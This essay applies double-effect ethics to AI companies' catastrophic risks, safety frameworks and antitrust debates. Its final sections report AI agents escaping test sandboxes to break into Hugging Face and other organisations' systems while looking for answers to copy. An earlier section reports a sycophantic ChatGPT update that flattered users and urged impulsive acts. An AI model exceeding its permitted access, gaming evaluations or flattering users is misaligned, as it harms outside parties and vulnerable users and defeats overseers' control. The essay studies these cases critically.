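In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) study futures in which AI takes over society's most important decisions. Assuming realistic attitudes to risk, they find that a planner would pay a great deal to reduce the danger of extinction, and might not build such AI at all if some danger remained. The planner would accept the gamble only if wealth could improve life without limit, and even then would pay very large sums for safety. Jones (2025) also finds that spending at least 1% of national output a year on reducing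 AI risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations count for nothing.

Bostrom is far more willing to take the risk. He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect to live about 1,400 more years instead of 40. A 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, so building it would raise average life expectancy even if there were nearly a 97% chance that it killed everyone. If success added only 20 years, building it would raise average life expectancy only if that chance were below 33%.

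Bostrom considers only people alive now, and in a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he says this isn't the view he would endorse all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for rushing towards superintelligence abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so he is among the people whose lives Bostrom argues superintelligence could extend, but he worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

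An average also doesn't show who is harmed and who benefits. Killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy by the same two years, but nobody would compare that to surgery. Bostrom's comparison works only if everyone takes the risk and everyone would get the treatment. Under those conditions, he has a better answer for the farmer than the example company does, because the farmer would be one of the patients. The farmer could still object that patients normally decide for themselves whether to have an operation.

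### If someone else would build it anyway

All these calculations compare the release with a world in which nobody takes the risk. The company may say that this world isn't possible, because a rival will build the same kind of system if the company doesn't. If that is true, and the company's release would lead every rival to give up, the total risk if it goes ahead is 1%.

If the total risk would be 0.9% with only the rivals' contribution, the company's release raises it to 1% and adds 800,000 expected deaths. If the risk would be 1.2% without the release, perhaps because the rivals are careless, the release lowers it to 1% and prevents 1.6 million expected deaths.

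A company that subtracts the risk its rivals would create anyway must also subtract the benefits they would provide anyway. Suppose its medicines would save 20 million people, of whom a rival's medicines would have saved 19 million. If we ignore the rivals, the release passes the weaker constraint, because it saves more than the required 16 million. If we take them into account and abstaining would leave the risk at 0.9%, the release adds 800,000 expected deaths. It would be wrong to weigh these against the full 20 million, since the release saves only 1 million extra people. That is less than the 1.6 million the constraint requires, so the release fails when rivals are counted, even though counting them was meant to justify it.

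A believer in double effect may object to judging the company only by the difference it makes, because Mangan's conditions are about the effects of a person's own act. If a factory poisons a village's river, the villagers can hold it responsible even if another factory would have used the same site and poisoned the river just as badly. Bomann-Larsen and Wiggen (2004), in *Responsibility in world business*, similarly say that a company must first take responsibility for its own actions and their effects on other people.

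If a company could excuse a harm because a rival would have caused it anyway, there might be nobody left to hold responsible. Suppose ten companies could each build a system that carries 8 million expected deaths, and any of them would step in if the others withdrew. Each could truthfully say that its release made no difference, and nobody would have to justify the expected deaths. One company withdrawing alone would save no one, but an agreement among all ten could remove the risk. A company that says its rivals leave it no choice should therefore support rules that bind them all. If it lobbies against such rules, it is helping to create the situation it uses as an excuse.

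In justifying the harm it causes, the company can count the deaths it prevents by displacing its rivals as a benefit, but it must give more weight to the deaths it causes. If it gives them twice the weight, the 8 million deaths it is expected to cause require benefits equal to saving 16 million lives. Preventing the rivals' catastrophe provides some of that benefit, and the rest must come from any good its medicines do beyond what the rivals' medicines would have done.

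| Total risk if the company abstains | Expected deaths from rivals' systems | Difference the release makes | Benefit still needed from extra medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 7.2 million | 800,000 more deaths | 8.8 million lives |
| 1.2% | 9.6 million | 1.6 million fewer deaths | 6.4 million lives |

On this view, the company could justify the release on safety grounds alone only if the risk would be at least 2% if the company held back, twice the 1% risk of releasing.

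Critics will find this perverse. If abstaining would raise the risk to 1.2%, the farmer's chance of dying would be about 0.12% if the company abstains and 0.1% if it goes ahead. He has no reason to prefer the greater danger just because a different company would be responsible for it. Constraints usually exist to stop people from sacrificing some for the benefit of others, but here the release would make everyone safer. A surgeon can recommend an operation without showing that it will halve her patient's risk of death.

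The critics are probably right about this case, if the risk really does fall for everyone. But the company would have to know that abstaining would lead to a risk of 1.2% rather than 0.9%, and its estimate depends on guesses about how rivals will behave. Because it has a product to sell, it also has a motive to think badly of its rivals. So even someone who sees no moral reason to count the company's own harm twice might keep the 2% threshold as a margin for error.

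## Reducing the harm and looking for safer alternatives

Suppose the example company's medicines are valuable enough to justify a 1% risk of 800 million deaths. The company would still act wrongly if it could have produced the same medicines at half the risk and didn't bother. The minimisation condition covers this case, but Mangan's four conditions don't, because an agent can meet all of them without taking any care to reduce the harm.

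### Walzer's double intention

Michael Walzer added the condition in his book *Just and Unjust Wars*. He thought proportionality was a weak constraint, and that double effect would give soldiers "a blanket justification" if nothing else limited it. A bomber with an important target can nearly always claim that some number of civilian deaths is proportionate.

Walzer's remedy, which Bomann-Larsen borrows, was a double intention to achieve the good and to reduce the foreseeable evil, even if this requires some sacrifice from oneself. Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, treats this as a central argument of Walzer's book because it affects how much danger soldiers must accept to protect civilians.

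Suppose a tactical bomber can attack a factory from a height no gun can reach, and expects to kill 30 civilians. If he flies lower, he can aim better and will probably kill only five, but he has a one-in-fifty chance of being shot down. Even if the factory is important enough to justify 30 deaths, on Walzer's view he should fly low, because he can greatly reduce the harm to others by taking a moderate risk himself.

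Walzer accepts that the risks soldiers must take have a limit, but he has no formula for finding it. According to McMahan, the dominant view among just war theorists is that soldiers should generally accept a greater risk themselves to avoid imposing a smaller one on civilians. McMahan warns against false precision about such trade-offs, since nobody in a war knows the probabilities even approximately. AI companies don't know the probabilities in their own case either. But a company that takes precautions usually risks money, time or its lead over rivals, and it is easier to ask people to give those up than to ask soldiers to risk their lives.

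Flying low is also evidence that the pilot doesn't need the deaths, since sparing civilians would ruin a terror bomber's plan. The evidence is convincing because flying low puts the pilot at greater risk. A company that didn't care about the harm would still take a precaution that made money. A lot of AI safety work is like this. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably reduces some dangers but also makes the model easier to sell. We learn more about a company's intentions when it turns down a profitable contract or postpones a release that its customers are waiting for.

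Critics of double effect can accept the minimisation condition without accepting Walzer's explanation of it. The factory's neighbours are just as safe if the pilot flies low only because he wants a medal. For Scanlon, the precaution itself would matter, and the pilot's motives would matter only for judging him.

### Asking the people at risk

Wiggen and Bomann-Larsen rewrote double effect for companies in their United Nations University book on business. They start by assuming that the company pursues a legitimate objective by legitimate means. If it does, its harmful side effects are permissible when it meets five criteria:

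1. The company assesses the risks and consults the people affected, both before it starts and while it operates.
2. The side effects do not serve as means to its objectives.
3. The side effects are proportionate to those objectives.
4. The company takes active steps to prevent or minimise them.
5. The company could not achieve its objectives with fewer side effects, or with none.

In practice, the fifth criterion comes before the fourth. A company should first look for a harmless way to reach its goal, and consider how to reduce the harm only if no harmless way exists.

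Their version of proportionality is unusually strict, because the company must be able to justify the side effects to the people who suffer them. They think a company might justify dismissing workers if keeping them would devastate both the company and the national economy, but could not justify letting people die. Taken literally, this standard would forbid the example company's release. It would also forbid selling a life-saving medicine that causes a few fatal allergic reactions, so it is too strict as a general rule.

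The demand for consultation comes from Deon Rossouw, a business ethicist who wrote another chapter of the book. He points out that an army can't consult the people it is about to attack, because by then negotiations have failed. Its commanders have to reason on their own, and double effect gives them a useful checklist. A company usually can consult the people its plan would affect, and Rossouw thinks it should, because people who deliberate alone have moral blind spots and those affected may know about dangers the company has missed.

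The example company can't interview 8 billion people. But it could show its staff's estimate to governments, including the farmer's, and ask doctors and patients whether the medicines are worth the risk. It could also pay independent groups to question people in places where it has no customers. None of this would count as consultation if the company kept the 1% estimate secret, since people can't give a useful opinion about a danger they haven't heard of.

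Asking people is also different from getting their permission, since a company could listen to many objections and go ahead anyway. Wiggen and Bomann-Larsen argue that if a company can't justify the side effects to the people affected, withdrawing may be its only responsible option.

### How much a company must give up

Rossouw demands less of companies than Walzer does of soldiers. He thinks business exists to create lasting value for everyone with a stake in it, and that a company therefore has a duty to itself to stay profitable. If precautions would endanger the business, he wants a compromise that may reduce its profits but does not threaten its survival. But if the company can't find a sustainable way to deal with the harm, he thinks it should never rule out closing the operation or moving it.

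For ordinary harms this is reasonable. A factory that dirties its neighbours' washing should pay for better filters, but perhaps not if the filters would bankrupt it and put the whole town out of work. When the harm could be 800 million deaths, the company's survival matters very little. If it closes, its investors lose money they chose to risk and its staff have to find other jobs. We ask pilots to accept much more than that to protect far fewer people. So the example company can't refuse a precaution just because it might put the company out of business, and should use Rossouw's allowance for closing down.

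Walzer's formula is about accepting burdens oneself, but patients can also die if a company delays a release. Suppose the company's medicines would prevent one in ten of the world's 62 million deaths a year. A six-month delay would then result in about 3.1 million more deaths. If six more months of testing would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, it would prevent 4 million expected deaths, and the company should wait. If testing would reduce the risk only to 0.9%, it would prevent 800,000 expected deaths, and patients could reasonably object. Giving double weight to the deaths the company causes would not change either answer.

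This gives the company a reason to start with the precautions whose costs it alone bears. It can hire more testers, pay outsiders to attack its system and refuse to sell the system for the most dangerous uses. A company that has done none of this should not cite dying patients as its reason for hurrying.

### Bhopal

The book's hardest case is the gas leak at Bhopal in central India, which the legal scholar Upendra Baxi describes in his chapter. Baxi supported the victims for nearly two decades and does not claim to be neutral.

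In the 1960s the Indian government wanted to grow more food and invited foreign companies to make pesticides in India. It considered proposals from the German company Bayer and the American company Union Carbide. Both relied on methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous chemical. Bayer proposed to make it only as needed and avoid storing large amounts. Union Carbide saw no harm in large-scale storage. The government asked for public comments, and one Indian company, Atul, objected that the plan would put people in danger. The government ignored the objection and chose Union Carbide.

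Bombay was the first choice of site for the plant, but the best available land there was too close to an ageing nuclear power station. The plant went to Bhopal's crowded old city instead. According to Baxi, M. N. Buch, the state's most senior civil servant, opposed this location and resigned in protest. Nobody consulted the people who lived nearby.

Baxi reports that Union Carbide's plant in West Virginia had computerised safety systems that gave early warning of faults, while the one in Bhopal relied on an outdated manual system. In 1982 a small leak killed two workers in Bhopal. The parent company ordered a safety audit, which found alarming problems, but didn't share the report with its Indian subsidiary's managers or the authorities. The managers in Bhopal shut down the refrigeration plant to save money, which Baxi says contributed greatly to the disaster.

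On the night of 2 December 1984, about 45 tons of methyl isocyanate gas escaped. The official death toll is about 2,500, but eyewitness accounts suggest 10,000. Union Carbide at first denied that the gas was methyl isocyanate or that it was harmful, and advised people to stay indoors with a wet towel over their faces. The company knew more than anyone about the chemical's effects but did not give doctors the information they needed to treat people properly.

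The Indian government sued Union Carbide for $3 billion and settled for $470 million. More than 200,000 people needed help, so the settlement came to less than $2,350 each. Union Carbide had fought a court order to pay $270 million in interim relief. Baxi argues that the company could have paid at once without admitting liability and deducted the money from the final settlement.

The deaths were a side effect by every test that separates means from side effects, because Union Carbide's pesticides would have sold just as well if the gas had never escaped. But the company failed the minimisation condition at nearly every stage. The clearest evidence is Bayer's proposal, which showed that a company could make this kind of pesticide without keeping tons of poison in stock. Bayer's method may have been more expensive, but the condition requires companies to accept some extra cost. Union Carbide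 could also have left the refrigeration on, which would have cost less than Bayer's method.

Union Carbide argued that the Indian authorities were responsible because they had invited the company in, approved the site and inspected the plant. The authorities do deserve a good deal of the blame, but their inspectors had not seen the company's safety audit. A company can't shift responsibility to a regulator if it has withheld the evidence from that regulator.

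### Whether a catastrophe can be a side effect

Baxi thinks the phrase "negative side-effects" strains belief when applied to a catastrophe like Bhopal. An accident that injures a few workers may be a misfortune that could happen even in a well-run factory, but a catastrophe harms huge numbers of people, possibly for generations, and the survivors experience it as an injustice. He writes that, for them, the so-called side effects destroyed everything they had planned for their lives.

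He is right about how "side effect" sounds. Most people know the phrase from medicine leaflets, where it usually refers to something like a dry mouth. If the example company's directors told the public that their system had "a possible side effect of 800 million deaths", they would sound mad or dishonest.

The objection doesn't show that the distinction fails, because the size of a harm has nothing to do with its role in the agent's plan. The Bhopal deaths were not a means, since they achieved nothing for anyone, but classifying them as a side effect doesn't excuse them. Almost everything Baxi condemns, from the storage tanks to the hidden audit, also violates Wiggen and Bomann-Larsen's criteria. Baxi accepts that the difficulties with their approach are not insurmountable.

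This reply answers only part of Baxi's complaint. Someone who starts from the company's plan tends to think first about the product and only then about how to soften its effects. With most harms this order does little damage, because a company can clean up a polluted river and compensate the fishermen. After a catastrophe there may be nobody to compensate and no company left to pay. The most important precautions are therefore the decisions about whether to make the dangerous thing, how much of it to keep and where. Baxi observes that the people who create such risks usually live far from the people who bear them, which makes those decisions easier to get wrong. He also worries, fairly, that companies could use double effect to make harmful business look respectable, which is a good reason to ask about alternatives before safeguards.

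### What AI companies promise

AI companies make most of their promises about catastrophic risk in safety frameworks. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of conditional promises. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of danger.

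Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within a few months, and that its policy led it to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons. It has used these safeguards on its more capable models since May 2025. This counts in Anthropic's favour under the minimisation condition, because it did the work before any law required it.

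Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. The two differ widely in three of the policy's four categories of danger.

| What the AI system can do | What Anthropic plans to do regardless | What it recommends for the whole industry |
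|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep filters, access controls and testing at least as strong as its present ones | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19 | Apply protections of at least that strength to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | Make it unlikely that even well-funded groups could reliably misuse or steal the system |
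| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Research better security, log all critical development work, test the system's behaviour and publish the results | Make a strong case that neither hostile states, company insiders nor the AI system itself will cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet the standard it recommends for known weapons, but says it can't guarantee safety on its own for systems that can automate research. It also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Double effect's proportionality condition requires that they do, and few companies in any industry offer to argue this in public.

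The framework does less well on consultation, because nobody asks people like the farmer whether they accept the risk. Anthropic will share its reports with its staff, its board and the trust that helps to choose the board, and in some circumstances it must get an outside expert review. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, which is a sensible rule, but their job is to check Anthropic's reasoning.

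Anthropic has also described a safer way to develop AI but said that it can't commit to following it alone. For some measures this is a good excuse, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is not currently possible. But a chemical company that can't build a tank to hold its poison can still decide not to make the poison, and Anthropic's original promise to pause was of this kind.

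### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic made the change mainly because of its rivals. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

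It also says that dangerous abilities turned out to be hard to measure. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't easily argue that they are safe. But passing doesn't prove they are dangerous, and more powerful models are available before longer laboratory trials finish. This uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act, and American politics had in any case moved towards competition and growth.

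Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in making commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the new policy replaced "tying [ourselves] to the mast" with more flexible responses.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some conclude that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Many now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not if it would interfere much with its business plans.

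The difficulty of measuring risk is a weak reason for dropping a promise to pause, even though it explains why Anthropic failed to convince others. When a company can't tell whether its product is dangerous, the minimisation condition calls for more care. Anthropic seems to agree, since it says it has applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases.

The argument about rivals is much better. If pausing would leave the field to more careless companies and raise the total risk, pausing isn't a safer alternative, and the minimisation condition doesn't require it. Whether pausing would have this effect depends on the facts at the time. Anthropic has built in some protection against deceiving itself. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company must analyse the competition, describe what it has done to encourage regulation, and get approval from both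 its board and its trust. But the company made the general change and gave up the promise because it predicted this problem, which had not yet arisen.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. These promises could cost it a great deal, because a company that uses a year's lead to work on safety gives up a year of selling a product that nobody else has.

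They don't cover a close race against at least one careless rival. The temptation to cut corners is greatest in such a race, and that kind of temptation is why people bind themselves in advance. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens when he heard them. A promise to be flexible would not have helped him. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but so does every other company, including those that never made a promise.

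Dropping the promise doesn't in itself violate the minimisation condition, because the condition is about what a company does to reduce harm. Anthropic could still pause when it should, but it has removed one of the better reasons to believe that it would. It also has options between stopping and carrying on as before, such as keeping a model internal for longer, releasing it only to vetted customers, or removing its most dangerous abilities. The argument about rivals would have to rule out these options too.

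### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

AI companies may be able to achieve a safer alternative together that none could achieve alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the American government to support an international system for slowing AI development. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead, whatever the others do.

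In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to compete less. Felstead (2026) warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that it might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei then asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies didn't need to wait for one.

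Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that will reduce the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

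The complaint about subscriptions is a weak moral argument. If a slowdown lowered the risk of mass death, a slightly worse chatbot would be a small loss, and the farmer wouldn't suffer even that. The plaintiffs' lawyer makes a better point when he says that private, self-serving agreements between powerful companies shouldn't control AI safety. Rossouw would have some sympathy with this, because an agreement among the leaders of four companies leaves out nearly everyone whose life is at stake, whereas the petition asked for a system backed by governments.

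President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, whose agency enforces antitrust law, doubted the AI companies' sincerity. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration later described their request for an antitrust exemption as digging a moat. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, though they also propose ways to organise safety talks.

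The suspicion is reasonable, since leading companies benefit from stopping others from catching up. The test for means and side effects can help determine whether an agreement is meant to do this. A rule that every company must test for certain dangerous abilities before training a larger model would still work if a dozen new competitors adopted it. But if the leading companies would lose interest in an agreement once newcomers could join on equal terms, then keeping newcomers out was part of its purpose.

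The companies may also have more freedom than they suggest. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law already offers several ways to cooperate on safety, with different degrees of protection and oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors to consider two views, including the similar one that existing antitrust principles make an exemption unnecessary. If an exemption is unnecessary, companies can't use the lack of one as an excuse for not sharing test results or agreeing on common safety standards. A joint limit on the speed of development is legally riskier. We can hardly blame a company for refusing to break the law, but it can still ask for the law to change, as several have.

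Asking for a slowdown doesn't satisfy the minimisation condition if the company could also slow down on its own. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that the leading companies could in theory do so at any time, but that competition, profit and the government's wish to stay ahead of China discourage them. Short pauses are possible. Two weeks after Amodei's essay, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its AI agents had escaped from a secure test environment. OpenAI had also put off selling shares to the public that year while it continued its safety work. It gave something up in both cases, so these decisions are better evidence of a double intention than statements in favour of caution.

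A long pause by one company is harder to justify if a careless rival would overtake the company. But a company with a six-month lead could spend most of that time on safety and still be in first place. Even without a lead, a company can make its own releases safer and support a rule that would slow everyone, even if its rivals would find the rule easier to meet.

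## Three kinds of AI company conduct judged step by step

The example company is easy to judge in one respect, because its aims and its 1% estimate are given. With a real company, an investigator has to work from blog posts, lawsuits and press reports, whose writers often had a reason to make the company look better or worse. As a result, the best available answer at some steps is conditional.

### Chatbots and people in distress

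In October 2025 OpenAI published figures showing that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users have conversations that suggest suicidal planning or intent, according to *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025). That is over a million people a week. *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns* reports that OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because many people have suicidal thoughts and some of them would confide in any chatbot.

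Two events earlier that year had shown how such conversations might go wrong. On 25 April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

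In August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependence. They later also alleged that it had weakened its rules on conversations about self-harm to keep people using the product. OpenAI denies that it caused Raine's death and has blamed misuse and unforeseeable use of ChatGPT.

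With the April update, OpenAI wanted to produce replies that people would like, which is an ordinary business aim and harmless in itself. Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that desirable qualities such as being supportive "can have unintended side effects". That may be true, but a payday lender could say the same about borrowers trapped in debt, so the claim needs checking.

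It is less clear what OpenAI foresaw. Before the release, some of its testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company went ahead because users who tried it liked it. The testers' vague unease did not amount to a prediction that somebody would act on a delusion. But the harm was foreseeable, even if nobody at the company foresaw it, because people have long known that flattery can be harmful and OpenAI could have tested for it.

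By October 2025 OpenAI knew much more. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that ChatGPT followed the company's rules on 91% of test prompts about suicide, up from 77%. If it did as well in real conversations, roughly 100,000 people a week would still get a reply that broke the rules. Testers tend to choose hard cases, so the true number may be far lower, and a reply can break a rule without hurting anyone. Even so, OpenAI could be practically certain that some bad replies would reach people in danger.

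Simons is lenient about statistically certain harm because the company doesn't know whom it will hurt. That reason does little to excuse OpenAI, which could count these conversations only by recognising them. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the company was already starting to route conversations with signs of acute distress to a model that applied its safety rules more consistently. A company that can tell during a conversation that the user is in danger has duties more like those of a lifeguard, who can see who needs help, than those of a railway, which knows only that some people will be hurt.

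### Whether engagement was a means

OpenAI's flattering model made people angrier or more impulsive, but those harms were side effects, because the model would have received just as many good ratings without them. This counts against the most serious charge under double effect, that OpenAI kept people engaged by harming them.

The flattery itself is harder to classify. Suppose a woman asks for an honest opinion of a foolish business plan and ChatGPT praises it. The praise misleads her, which is a small harm in itself, and leads her to rate the answer highly. But people intend something as a means only if they know they are using it. If OpenAI thought that users were rewarding helpful answers, it didn't intend to mislead them. If it had kept the update after learning that flattery explained the ratings, flattery would have become its chosen means.

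OpenAI withdrew the update, much as Foot's tram driver lets the man in the tunnel escape. This is decent evidence about OpenAI's intentions, but it isn't conclusive because the update's flattery was already a big news story and keeping the update would have been embarrassing.

Emotional dependence could also be a means, as it was for the invented companion chatbot that earned most of its income from a few compulsive users. OpenAI's figures suggest that its business doesn't depend on such users. If 0.15% of users are unusually attached, and each were worth 50 times as much as an ordinary user, they would still provide only about 7% of its income. OpenAI could afford for all of them to use its product less. But this calculation relies on OpenAI's own definition of attachment, and the families suing it would probably count more people.

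A company can also adopt a harmful means in a single decision without depending on it for survival. The Raine family alleges such a decision, in which OpenAI changed a rule so that ChatGPT would keep talking to people who mentioned self-harm. If OpenAI did change the rule, it might have done so because an abrupt ending could leave someone alone at the worst moment, or because longer conversations improved its usage figures. If internal documents showed that managers wanted the extra usage and knew it came from people who couldn't stop, then compulsive use was their means. Even then, the death would be a side effect, because nothing the company stood to gain depended on it.

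A later experiment makes it less likely that OpenAI depends on people being at risk. The company added what it calls safety summaries, which help ChatGPT notice a danger that builds up gradually. OpenAI found that in everyday chats users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. If people like the safer product just as much, the danger isn't what attracts them. For the same reason, OpenAI probably lost few customers by adding the summaries, so adding them is weak evidence of the sacrifice that Walzer asks for.

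Quinn's definition of direct agency is less favourable to the company. OpenAI wants people to talk to ChatGPT, and the harm comes through those conversations. In a post on helping people in crisis, OpenAI wrote that it was strengthening its safeguards to keep them reliable in long conversations. If they were failing there, the people who used the product most had the least protection. Quinn's definition, read literally, would make this opportunistic agency, since the company profits from the same involvement that hurts them. McMahan's version would apply only if OpenAI believed that the conversation would bring the person significant harm or a high probability of it. That condition is plainly not met for most users, but it could be met for someone whom the company's own software has identified as suicidal and whom ChatGPT is answering badly.

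### How much care was enough

Some of the benefits go to the people at risk. Someone with nobody to call at three in the morning may be better off with a chatbot that urges her to ring a crisis line than with nothing. This makes her position a little like that of the surgeon's patient, who has her own reason to accept the danger. The argument is weaker for a 16-year-old, since even Masek, who would leave most such choices to customers, excludes children. To weigh the good against the harm, we would need to know how many people ChatGPT has steered towards help as well as how many bad replies it has given.

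The April update has the weakest defence. Nobody needed a more flattering chatbot, and a few more weeks of testing would have done OpenAI very little harm.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, is a closer case. OpenAI recalls in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) that at launch it was still working to strengthen safety around mental and emotional distress. On 3 October it improved the default model, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports 65–80% fewer unsatisfactory replies. A critic can say that OpenAI should have done this work before launch, since it knew about the weakness and fixed much of it within two months. OpenAI can reply that delay would have left people with GPT-4o, which it considered worse in an emergency. That reply is reasonable if those were the only options,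 but OpenAI could also have released GPT-5 to adults first.

Some plaintiffs don't need to show intent. Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more lawsuits against OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of negligence, including in the case of a 15-year-old who died. Eight American states sued the company the same week. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the states' accusations resemble those Meta had recently settled over its social media products. The states coordinated their suits, which contain large identical passages, so the eight complaints are not independent pieces of evidence.

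On the public evidence, OpenAI does not appear to use the harm as a means of making money, and the stronger complaint is that it took too little care. Someone who reads Quinn literally will demand a better justification than someone who follows McMahan. But both should change their minds if a court obtains documents showing that managers valued usage because people couldn't stop.

### Agents that left their test environments

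In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from the isolated network where OpenAI was testing them. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

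The news led Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its past test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions.

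Both companies were measuring how well their models could break into computers so that they could choose suitable safeguards before release. The tests required attacks only on targets set up for the exercise. A firm that gives a trainee locksmith a difficult practice lock doesn't intend him to break into the house next door, even if he does so to finish the exercise. What the models were trying to do is therefore poor evidence of what the companies intended.

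The intrusions were also useless to the companies. OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do by themselves, but the agents were looking for answers to copy, and they didn't even improve their scores. OpenAI's test would have gone better if Hugging Face had not existed, so the harm to Hugging Face was a side effect and a case of indirect agency.

Another incident is harder to classify. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. If they only wanted a realistic setting, involving other people's computers did not serve their purpose, so their agency was still indirect. But if testers want to find out how a model treats strangers'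 computers, the strangers become part of the experiment, and Quinn would expect the testers to ask them first.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic foresaw

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet when it wasn't supposed to. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team made repairs and the tests resumed, and within days the agents were inside Hugging Face.

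OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage didn't understand the significance of what the other team had seen in May. This doesn't fully excuse the company on French's account of corporate intention, because the June alert went to people whose job was to act on it. OpenAI arguably foresaw that its agents might get out again. It is less certain that it foresaw a break-in at another company. But *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports an allegation that thousands of OpenAI agents had already taken control of a German website in May. If OpenAI understood that incident at the time, it could hardly have been surprised by what happened in July.

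Anthropic had less warning because it hadn't looked. It told its models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the connection open. Neither firm knew this until late July, although the earliest incident was in April. So Anthropic didn't foresee the intrusions, but it could have. It admits that checking the connection beforehand, or watching the tests as they ran, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

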